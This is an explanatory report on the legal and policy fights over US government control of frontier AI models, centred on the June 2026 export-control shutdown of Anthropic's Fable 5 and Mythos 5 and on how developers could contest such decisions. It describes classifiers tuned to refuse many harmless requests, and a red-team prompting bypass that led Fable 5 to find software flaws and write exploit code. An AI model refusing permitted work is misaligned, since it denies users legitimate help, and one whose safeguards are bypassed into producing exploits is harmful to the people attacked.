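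These cases most help an AI developer that wants to publish its training code, which programmers can read and discuss. Weights are more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the Bernstein panel did not extend its ruling to object code. Mark and Scher, like LawAI, think weights have a weaker claim to protection than code because they tell a computer what to do and people can't read them. A developer could reply that researchers learn a great deal from studying one another's weights, and that source code also tells computers what to do.

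Model outputs look the most like ordinary speech. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, although the model itself has no speech rights. This could help a customer challenge a restriction on access, since the customer would lose a tool for writing and research. The government would answer that it is restricting a hacking tool, regardless of the opinions people express with it.

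That answer would be fairly convincing for a closed model with strong hacking abilities, especially if the government had published its criteria and the developer could quickly get a hearing before a judge. It would be less convincing if officials restricted a research paper or demanded changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. The Supreme Court has not decided how any of this applies to AI models, so even a carefully written law would carry some risk.

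### Compliance without a statute

Officials can often get what they want from AI developers by putting conditions in federal contracts. The federal government is an important customer for many developers, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes. An agency could, for example, buy only from developers that submit their models for testing. Courts generally allow a president to order such conditions if they have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI thinks the government could also require its contractors to avoid suppliers that refuse the conditions, though it calls this a novel and aggressive use of the power. A company could still avoid the conditions by giving up sales to both the government and its contractors.

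Officials can also threaten to use powers they already have. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next frontier developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers considering skipping the review now knew this. The legal basis for the June letter may be weak, but a developer that defies BIS could lose weeks of sales before a court decides. Developers can sometimes sue over informal pressure, but they must show that officials went beyond persuasion.

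The third method is to offer favours to companies that cooperate, by letting them help write the framework and choose the trusted partners. Just Security argues that the largest developers may prefer this arrangement to a statute, because they have the access to shape it and can use it to protect their position. The August briefing is consistent with this argument, since a few companies saw rules that their competitors could not read. But the briefing doesn't show that the companies asked for the system, and OpenAI has told reporters it wants mandatory evaluations.

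### Is the framework de facto licensing?

Critics on both the left and the right think the United States now has a de facto licensing system, in which developers are legally free to release a model but in practice wait for the government's consent. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, adds that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

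Their best evidence is the restricted launch of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the Fable 5 letter, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called "bad news". The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report from 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day. Their case is stronger because Kessler, who heads the agency that sends the letters, presented export controls as the alternative to volunteering.

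The opposing argument starts with the text of the order, which rules out reading the review as a mandatory licensing scheme. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing, and its concern that developers might decline to join would make little sense if the review were a true licence. A developer that skips this review breaks no law unless the government separately imposes a control, whereas under a licensing system, releasing a model without approval is itself an offence.

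Defenders can also argue that the government was improvising in June and July in response to new hacking abilities, so those events may not show how the finished framework will work. Kessler told Congress that the government based its letter to Anthropic on its own evaluation of the risk. The administration says it acted only after Anthropic refused to fix a specific weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputes how serious the weakness was. OpenAI called its limited launch a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a regular process, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

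The critics are right about GPT-5.6, which meets the definition whatever officials intended. They have less evidence that the August framework works the same way, because its text is secret and it reportedly doesn't cover open models. The pressure to wait for consent also depends on the developer, since export controls threaten a company with a closed model and customers around the world much more than one that has already published its weights.

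The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects a more gradual change. It notes that voluntary schemes tend to become the standard of care once enough companies join, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or reputational damage. Customers and insurers could then ask for a government review even if officials never threatened anyone. The best evidence against the critics would be a developer declining a review, releasing a model above the threshold and facing no retaliation.

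## What happened when the US government shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. As a safety margin, the company set them to block many harmless requests too. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders Anthropic's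 strongest hacking models.

Anthropic says American officials and the UK AI Security Institute helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic told officials about the release date several times and they did not object.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when officials asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. The Post also reported that the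 NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about other developers' models as well. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

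On Friday 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

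The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

### Did officials ask first?

Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, wrote the next day that officials had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Bessent reportedly told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

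Anthropic's side describes an ultimatum. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had received no earlier sign that officials considered Fable 5 a national security threat. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a bypass, and the government's letter contained no details.

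Anthropic and the government both say that they talked on Friday and that Anthropic argued against withdrawing the models. They disagree about when the talks began. One official told Axios that they had lasted for hours early that day, before the 1 p.m. call. Anthropic knew about the bypass because Amazon had reported it. But even on the government's timeline, the company had only about a day between Jassy's call to Bessent and a worldwide licence requirement.

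### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic argued from the start that other public models could do the same things, and it later tested this claim. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its description of the incident changed slightly. On 12 June it wrote of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" without mentioning exploit code, which it did mention in its 30 June account. But Anthropic has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives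 and experts made the wider point in an open letter that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

The administration's best answer is that the flaws in the report were only a sample. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. If a trick gets past Fable 5's classifiers once, a variation might give users access to abilities that weaker models lack, and testing weaker models on the same few flaws can't rule that out. Anthropic replies that the trick was narrow and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

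Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a policy disagreement underlying the dispute about facts. Officials could restrict a model only when it adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence works only under the first rule. Hoefer sees a serious case for the broader rule, because a government can't recall an ability once it has spread. But that rule would cover nearly every frontier model, and the administration restricted only Anthropic's.

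Some observers therefore suspected retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection, according to Fortune (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by publicly citing the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. His remark shows hostility at the Pentagon, but it is not evidence of why Lutnick, who runs a different department, sent the letter.

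### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. Ten days later, Lutnick partly relented.

His letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, since they could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public.

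On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Lutnick named three commitments that Anthropic had made, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*:

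- to look for security risks proactively and address them
- to help develop standards for future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved US organisations. Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement for that model too, so the limit seems to have depended on Anthropic's agreement. The company said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad.

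Anthropic also fixed the reported problem by training a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The classifier makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming than it did before.

Anthropic's promises go well beyond that repair. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also assign staff to work with the testers, contribute computing power and share its reports on attackers before publication. Anthropic says some of this continues earlier work with the government. But the restriction applied to two existing models and ended with commitments about future ones, which Anthropic made while its main product was off the market.

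### The letter's two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, the same kind of private notice that Nvidia received in 2022. BIS can send such letters without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, usually to restrict sales to specific customers. Public restrictions often follow. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign customer.

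It cited two legal provisions. The first is section 744.22 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Its main rule forbids an unlicensed export when the exporter knows that the item is intended for military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Paragraph (b) also lets BIS require a licence for specific exports, regardless of what the exporter knows, when it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will be put to such a use or diverted to a military-intelligence user.

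This fits a ban on all foreign nationals poorly. The letter applied to a nurse in Toronto and a German engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office, neither of whom is a Chinese military-intelligence user. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, according to Axios, so much of the letter's effect fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

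The government can reply that the word "diverted" covers this. An intelligence service could open an account through a front company in Canada, and a developer that can't verify nationality can't easily detect it. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent". But someone could divert almost any online product, so if that possibility were enough to justify a licence requirement, the list of countries in the regulation would hardly limit BIS. The letter of 26 June weakens the argument further, because it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees as a group.

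The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, comes from the Export Control Reform Act. The text, reproduced by FindLaw, expressly allows interim controls, such as telling a person that an export needs a licence, which supports the use of a letter. But the controls must apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the joint process with public comment.

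Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the statute's process and, if not, why it could skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered in July when he told a House committee that the department's is-informed letter had not gone through an interagency review, S&P Global reported. He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, so he did not directly address subsection (a).

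The more natural reading of the sentence is that agencies first identify a technology and can then use letters while BIS writes detailed rules for it. The department could argue that "interim" controls would be useless if it had to finish the whole process first. That is a reasonable point about urgency, but it ignores the phrase about identified technology.

### Has anything been exported?

Even if both provisions applied, the letter could restrict only exports, reexports and transfers. Suppose a Canadian programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a page of code. A server in the United States runs the model and sends text back to Toronto, while the model's weights stay on the server.

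If the programmer moves to Boston on a work visa and sends the same request, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule. That rule applies only if someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person.

The answer therefore depends on what the foreign national receives. The table applies to unpublished material that is subject to the export regulations. Even then, an export needs a licence only if a rule or a letter requires one.

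| Type of access | What the person receives | Person abroad | Foreign national in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading weights | A complete copy of the trained model | Export | Probably a deemed export |
| Reading source code | Instructions that people can study and change | Export | Deemed export |
| Receiving object code to run | A working program that people can't easily read | Export | Not a deemed export |
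| Using a cloud service | The answers only | Not an export, on BIS's past advice | Not a deemed export, on the same reasoning |

The government's case is strongest for model weights, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without Anthropic. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both treat weights as technology. A developer could argue that they are closer to object code, which people also can't read. If a court agreed, sending weights abroad would still be an export, but giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco would not be a deemed export.

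The letter is weakest on cloud access. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the agency's website in June. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. Chatting with Fable 5 does not reveal its weights, design or code.

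Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology. Such access may be what worries a security official, because a foreign spy who can use a hacking model has little need to own it. But Congress wrote the statute in terms of items and technology, and the House has passed a separate bill to cover remote access.

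The exemption for published software gave Anthropic a weaker defence. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of potential users, but they could use it only through Anthropic and its partners. They could not obtain the model itself or pass it on, so it is hard to call Fable 5 published.

### The government's two best replies

The first reply is that someone can distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. The copy can acquire many of the original's abilities even though its makers never see the weights. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it would be awkward for the company to dismiss the risk.

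Harvard Law Review points out that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from it. The possibility of reconstruction should therefore not count for a chatbot either. The comparison isn't exact, since distillation may be a more practical way to copy a model's abilities. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, and the Toronto programmer asked one. The risk of distillation could support limits on bulk use or on particular laboratories, but it is a much weaker reason for a ban that begins with the first prompt.

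Rozenshtein raises the second reply, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a user in another country, that text might qualify. The problem of release would not arise, because the user plainly receives the answer.

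But most answers are about other things, such as tax forms or holiday plans. Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The strength of that argument depends on what the bypass made possible, which is disputed. The government would have little basis for the precaution if the bypass produced only routine security work. If it opened up the model's full hacking ability, any foreign user might have extracted controlled technology, but BIS would still have to explain why potential access now counts as a release.

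Under the rules as BIS had explained them, an ordinary exchange with a cloud model is not an export, although a particular answer might be. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and did not yet know which provisions Lutnick had cited.

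Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, known as 0Y521, once it had identified the technical features that concern it. Other developers could then check whether the control covered their models. They would still need to know how the rules apply to cloud access, because listing a model does not make a conversation with it an export.

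### What the public saw

Most of the public evidence came from people with a stake in the dispute. Reporters obtained Lutnick's letters, Anthropic published its own tests, and officials gave their side in social media posts and anonymous interviews. During the shutdown, only a few outsiders, such as Moussouris, had read Amazon's report, and the rest had only descriptions of it. The government did not disclose a specific threat. Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the bypass, but officials published no criteria for judging a fix.

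Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said that was CAISI's function. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, since officials could have thought that strong safeguards were still not enough for such a capable model. Without CAISI's findings and their date, outsiders can't tell whether its testers supported the shutdown, opposed it or had not finished their work when Lutnick signed the letter.

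Unconfirmed reports suggested that officials acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would explain the choice of a military-intelligence rule much better than Amazon's bypass does. Hoefer notes that the account came from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

The four members of Congress had asked for the technical evaluations behind the letter, the names of the bodies that took part and any comparison with other models. They offered to hold a classified meeting if necessary, so officials could have answered without publishing anything sensitive.

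The Export Control Reform Act shields most licensing decisions from ordinary judicial review. The first known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, before any court had ruled on whether he had the power to impose it.

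## How can a developer contest a decision based on secret evidence?

A hypothetical San Francisco developer, Calder, has lent the government a new closed model for testing. Officials then tell it one of three things: the model is a covered frontier model, they would like Calder to delay its release, or Calder may not release it. They say the evidence is classified, but Calder thinks the testers made a mistake.

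Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets judges set aside decisions that exceed an agency's powers or lack a reasoned explanation. Calder would have trouble using it in each of the three situations, for different reasons.

### Officials call the model covered

Calder can't sue under Executive Order 14409 itself, because Trump included a clause denying anyone enforceable rights under it. That clause doesn't cancel rights under other laws, so Calder could try suing under the Administrative Procedure Act. But courts review only final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is final when it ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The NSA director's designation has no legal consequences by itself, since the framework is voluntary and Calder could release the model the next day, so a judge would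 probably dismiss the suit.

That could change if officials attached consequences to the designation. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a peat-mining company challenged an official finding that its land contained protected waters. The finding didn't order the company to do anything, but the opposite finding would have shielded it from government enforcement for five years. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed. Calder could make a similar argument if, for example, a later rule imposed security requirements on every covered model.

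In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not deprive anyone of liberty or property under the Constitution, so Calder would need to show more than that the label hurt its reputation. For now, Calder's best option is to ask the testers for the model version, the safeguards and the number of attempts they used, and to request another run, though they can refuse.

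### Officials ask for a delay

A request has no legal force, but it may carry a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. Although the commission had no power to ban a book, the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

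The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices held that the association could pursue its claim. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and regulatory power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

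Calder could point to the warning that Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress about the agency's tools for restricting a model. If a BIS official then phoned to ask for a delay, Calder could reasonably take the request as a threat. Calder would have a much weaker case if a NIST scientist with no power over exports asked for another week to finish a test.

Calder would also have to show that officials were suppressing speech, which would be hard if they had asked for the delay only because of the model's hacking ability. Proving that official pressure caused the delay could also be difficult. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts, but the Supreme Court found too little evidence that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the users' specific harm. Calder is better placed than those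 users to prove causation because officials spoke to it directly. It should keep a written record of the calls, and it would weaken its case by publicly describing the delay as its own choice.

If Calder won, a judge could order officials to stop making threats, but the order wouldn't stop BIS from imposing a lawful export control the following week. Calder would also be unlikely to get money. Vullo was a state official, and the civil rights statute that allows damages suits against state officials doesn't cover federal ones. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court also refused to create a damages claim for First Amendment retaliation by federal officers.

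### Officials forbid the release

Suppose BIS instead sends Calder a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, requiring a licence before any foreign national can use the model. Calder can apply for the licence, and BIS must decide the application or refer it to a higher level within 90 days. If BIS intends to refuse, its rules require it to tell Calder why, as far as national security allows, and to give Calder 20 days to reply.

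Calder can also appeal to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, the post Kessler held in July. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary suspends it. If the Commerce Secretary signed the letter, as Lutnick did in Anthropic's case, Calder would be asking the Under Secretary to overrule his boss. Kessler has also defended the June letter before Congress, as S&P Global reported.

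Negotiation may work faster than an appeal. Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 after two weeks, writing in a letter quoted by Axios that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress". But a developer negotiates at a disadvantage when it doesn't know what officials want. Just Security urged the Commerce Department to explain publicly what threat it was addressing, what would resolve it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness.

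If the talks fail, Calder can't take the usual route to court, because Congress exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The exceptions mainly concern penalties. The department would have to offer Calder a formal hearing before imposing a civil penalty for defying the letter, but Calder would get no such hearing if it obeyed. Few executives would choose to defy the letter, since a wilful violation can carry up to 20 years in prison.

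In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended repealing an earlier export statute's version of the exemption as unnecessary. A National Academy of Sciences study had already recommended repeal. Congress nevertheless included the exemption in the 2018 Act.

A company can still ask a court to find that an exempt agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered such a claim from a spinning mill in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department had accused the mill of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American exports.

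A claim passes the court's test only if the bar on ordinary review is implied rather than express, the company has no other procedure for review, and the agency plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough. The court also gives the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security. It had compared such a claim to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025.

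The standard of review can decide a case. FedEx sued over its liability for carrying controlled goods that it might not know were in a parcel, and it lost under a standard that is harder for challengers to meet than the APA's usual one. *Contrary to National Security*, an article on the Entity List, suggests that FedEx might have done better under the usual standard.

The test also makes BIS's own guidance less useful to Calder. BIS has advised for years that using software remotely is not an export, which would be a strong point in an ordinary case, but the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can ever support an *ultra vires* claim. Calder would have to argue that Congress's definition of an export does not include a conversation with a model on an American server.

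Calder could add that agencies never identified its technology through the joint process in the statute. The government could answer with *Changji Esquel*, in which the mill argued that the provision on the Entity List did not mention human rights. The court rejected that argument, relying on the Commerce Secretary's residual power under the Act to take any other action that is necessary to carry it out and not prohibited by law.

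Calder's closest thing to a clear prohibition is the rule that Commerce can't use the emerging-technology section to control "informational materials". But no court has settled whether a model counts as such material, and until one does, judges are unlikely to find that the department's position plainly violates the rule.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Some lawyers hope this will help, and *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) identifies BIS as an agency that depends heavily on broad terms such as "national security". But the Court based its decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, and export functions are exempt from them. The ruling would probably help Calder more if officials had used a different law, such as the one behind economic sanctions.

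The administration has tried to loosen the APA's requirements for other trade measures. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all agency efforts to control international trade are a "foreign affairs function", a category exempt from some of the Act's procedures, including public comment on new rules. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to make the final decision.

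### What the government has to disclose

Calder can also bring a constitutional claim. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking anyone's property without due process of law, and courts require very clear evidence before concluding that Congress meant to block such claims.

The main precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012. The committee, known as CFIUS, reviews foreign investments for security risks, and on its advice President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the projects. The D.C. Circuit (2014) held that he had violated due process. Before acting, the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond to that evidence. Ralls had met officials and submitted arguments, but it could not address their concerns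 without knowing what those concerns were.

Two parts of the ruling would help Calder. The judges did not require Ralls to prove that a reply would have changed the president's mind. They also found that Ralls kept its rights even though it had not sought approval before the purchase, because the scheme was voluntary. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped the voluntary AI review would keep its right to a fair procedure.

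The government would argue that Calder has lost less than Ralls did. Ralls had to give up property worth about $6 million, while Calder keeps its model and loses foreign sales. The Supreme Court said in 1933 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Calder could reply that it already has contracts, which are a form of property. If it also claimed the loss of American customers it had to disconnect because it couldn't check their nationality, officials might answer that they never asked it to disconnect them. Calder would have a better claim after launch, when it has customers to lose.

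Officials might also say they had no time for a hearing. Courts let the government act before a hearing in a real emergency. In a 1908 case, the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize rotten poultry and let the owner contest the seizure afterwards. A newly discovered way around a hacking model's safeguards might be similarly urgent, but that would only justify postponing the hearing, not cancelling it.

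The notice must also be specific enough for the company to respond to. Gizmodo pointed out that Lutnick's letter didn't mention any cybersecurity concerns. A company that had only the letter could not have known which weakness to fix. Anthropic had already made a due-process claim against an earlier measure, its supply-chain designation.

Even a complete win on this ground would not bring Calder's model back. In Ralls's case, the D.C. Circuit ordered only a fairer procedure and declined to judge whether the wind farms threatened national security. Ralls and the government settled the following year.

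### When only the judge sees the evidence

In *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit repeated that due process does not require the government to disclose classified evidence. Officials can often show it to the judge *ex parte*, meaning the other side doesn't see it. Congress expressly allows this in sanctions cases, and courts have accepted it in others.

A judge who reads the evidence without the developer present can at least check that it exists and has some connection to the decision, but no one present has a reason to challenge it. If the testers had run an old version of the model, a Calder engineer might notice in minutes, while a judge reading a summary of the scores probably would not. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which removes the evidence from the case altogether and sometimes forces the judge to dismiss the lawsuit.

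Judges can avoid the problem by deciding the case without the secret evidence. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The government had filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The justices relied on the public record alone, as the appeals court had done. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns" and suggested that Congress or the federal courts' rules committee consider how to handle it.

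TikTok lost anyway because the justices found enough in the public record to support the law and gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment about what China might do. They did not require proof that China had already used TikTok to collect Americans' data. A developer that persuades a judge to disregard the classified file may therefore still lose if the public evidence is reasonably good.

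Calder could distinguish its case from TikTok's because the public record against TikTok was unusually full. Congress had debated and passed a law, a House report described the risks, and officials had spent years negotiating with the company. A short letter to one developer has no comparable record behind it. But the justices did not bar courts from using secret evidence, so the government could still ask the judge in Calder's case to read it.

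### Xiaomi's two-page memo

A national security decision can fail in court if the public record contains little evidence for it. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker, as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from owning its shares. The department gave no explanation at the time, but produced a two-page memo after Xiaomi sued.

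In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the department's memo did not explain its designation of Xiaomi. The memo's two facts about the company were that a Chinese ministry had given its chief executive an award for building "Socialism with Chinese Characteristics" and that it planned to invest in 5G networks and AI. Officials had misquoted the statute and had not connected either fact to the legal test, which asked whether the Chinese military or government owned, controlled or was affiliated with the company. The judge rejected the department's argument that "affiliated" could mean sharing a common purpose, and blocked the designation even though courts owe officials extra deference on national security. The government dropped the designation two months later.

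Calder could copy this approach only if the APA applied, as it did to Xiaomi's listing. Xiaomi's suit forced the department to produce its reasoning, and the judge then examined whether it made sense. An export letter is exempt from that kind of review, so one based on an equally weak memo might survive. Xiaomi's case also depended on a statute with fairly specific criteria. If a statute let officials act whenever they saw a risk to national security, a judge would have fewer criteria to check the memo against. An agency that loses because it explained its decision badly can often try again with a better memo.

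### Will a ruling come in time?

Xiaomi won six weeks after it sued, three days before the restrictions were due to begin. That is fast for a federal court, but the Fable 5 shutdown lasted only nineteen days.

A company can ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the measure until the case is decided. It has to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction is fair and in the public interest. Courts don't usually treat lost money as irreparable, because the loser can pay it back later. But the federal government is generally immune from damages in these cases, so Xiaomi could count its unrecoverable financial losses as well as the harm to its reputation. Calder could do the same, but it would still have to show that it would probably win, which is very hard under the *ultra vires* test.

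If the government withdraws the letter before a ruling, it will ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. The developer could cite *Ralls* in response. CFIUS's own order against Ralls lasted only 57 days before the president replaced it, but the court still reviewed it because the order was too short-lived to litigate fully and the company might face another one. The D.C. Circuit generally considers anything under two years too short, provided that such measures are typically brief. The law limited CFIUS orders of that kind to about 90 days. A letter from BIS has no fixed end date, so the government could argue that a nineteen-day restriction is not typical of such letters.

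Calder could also cite *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The government had taken a man off the No Fly List while he was suing over it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that his case could continue because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. A developer planning another model has a similar worry, especially if officials lifted the first restriction without admitting a mistake.

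### Summaries, cleared lawyers and special advocates

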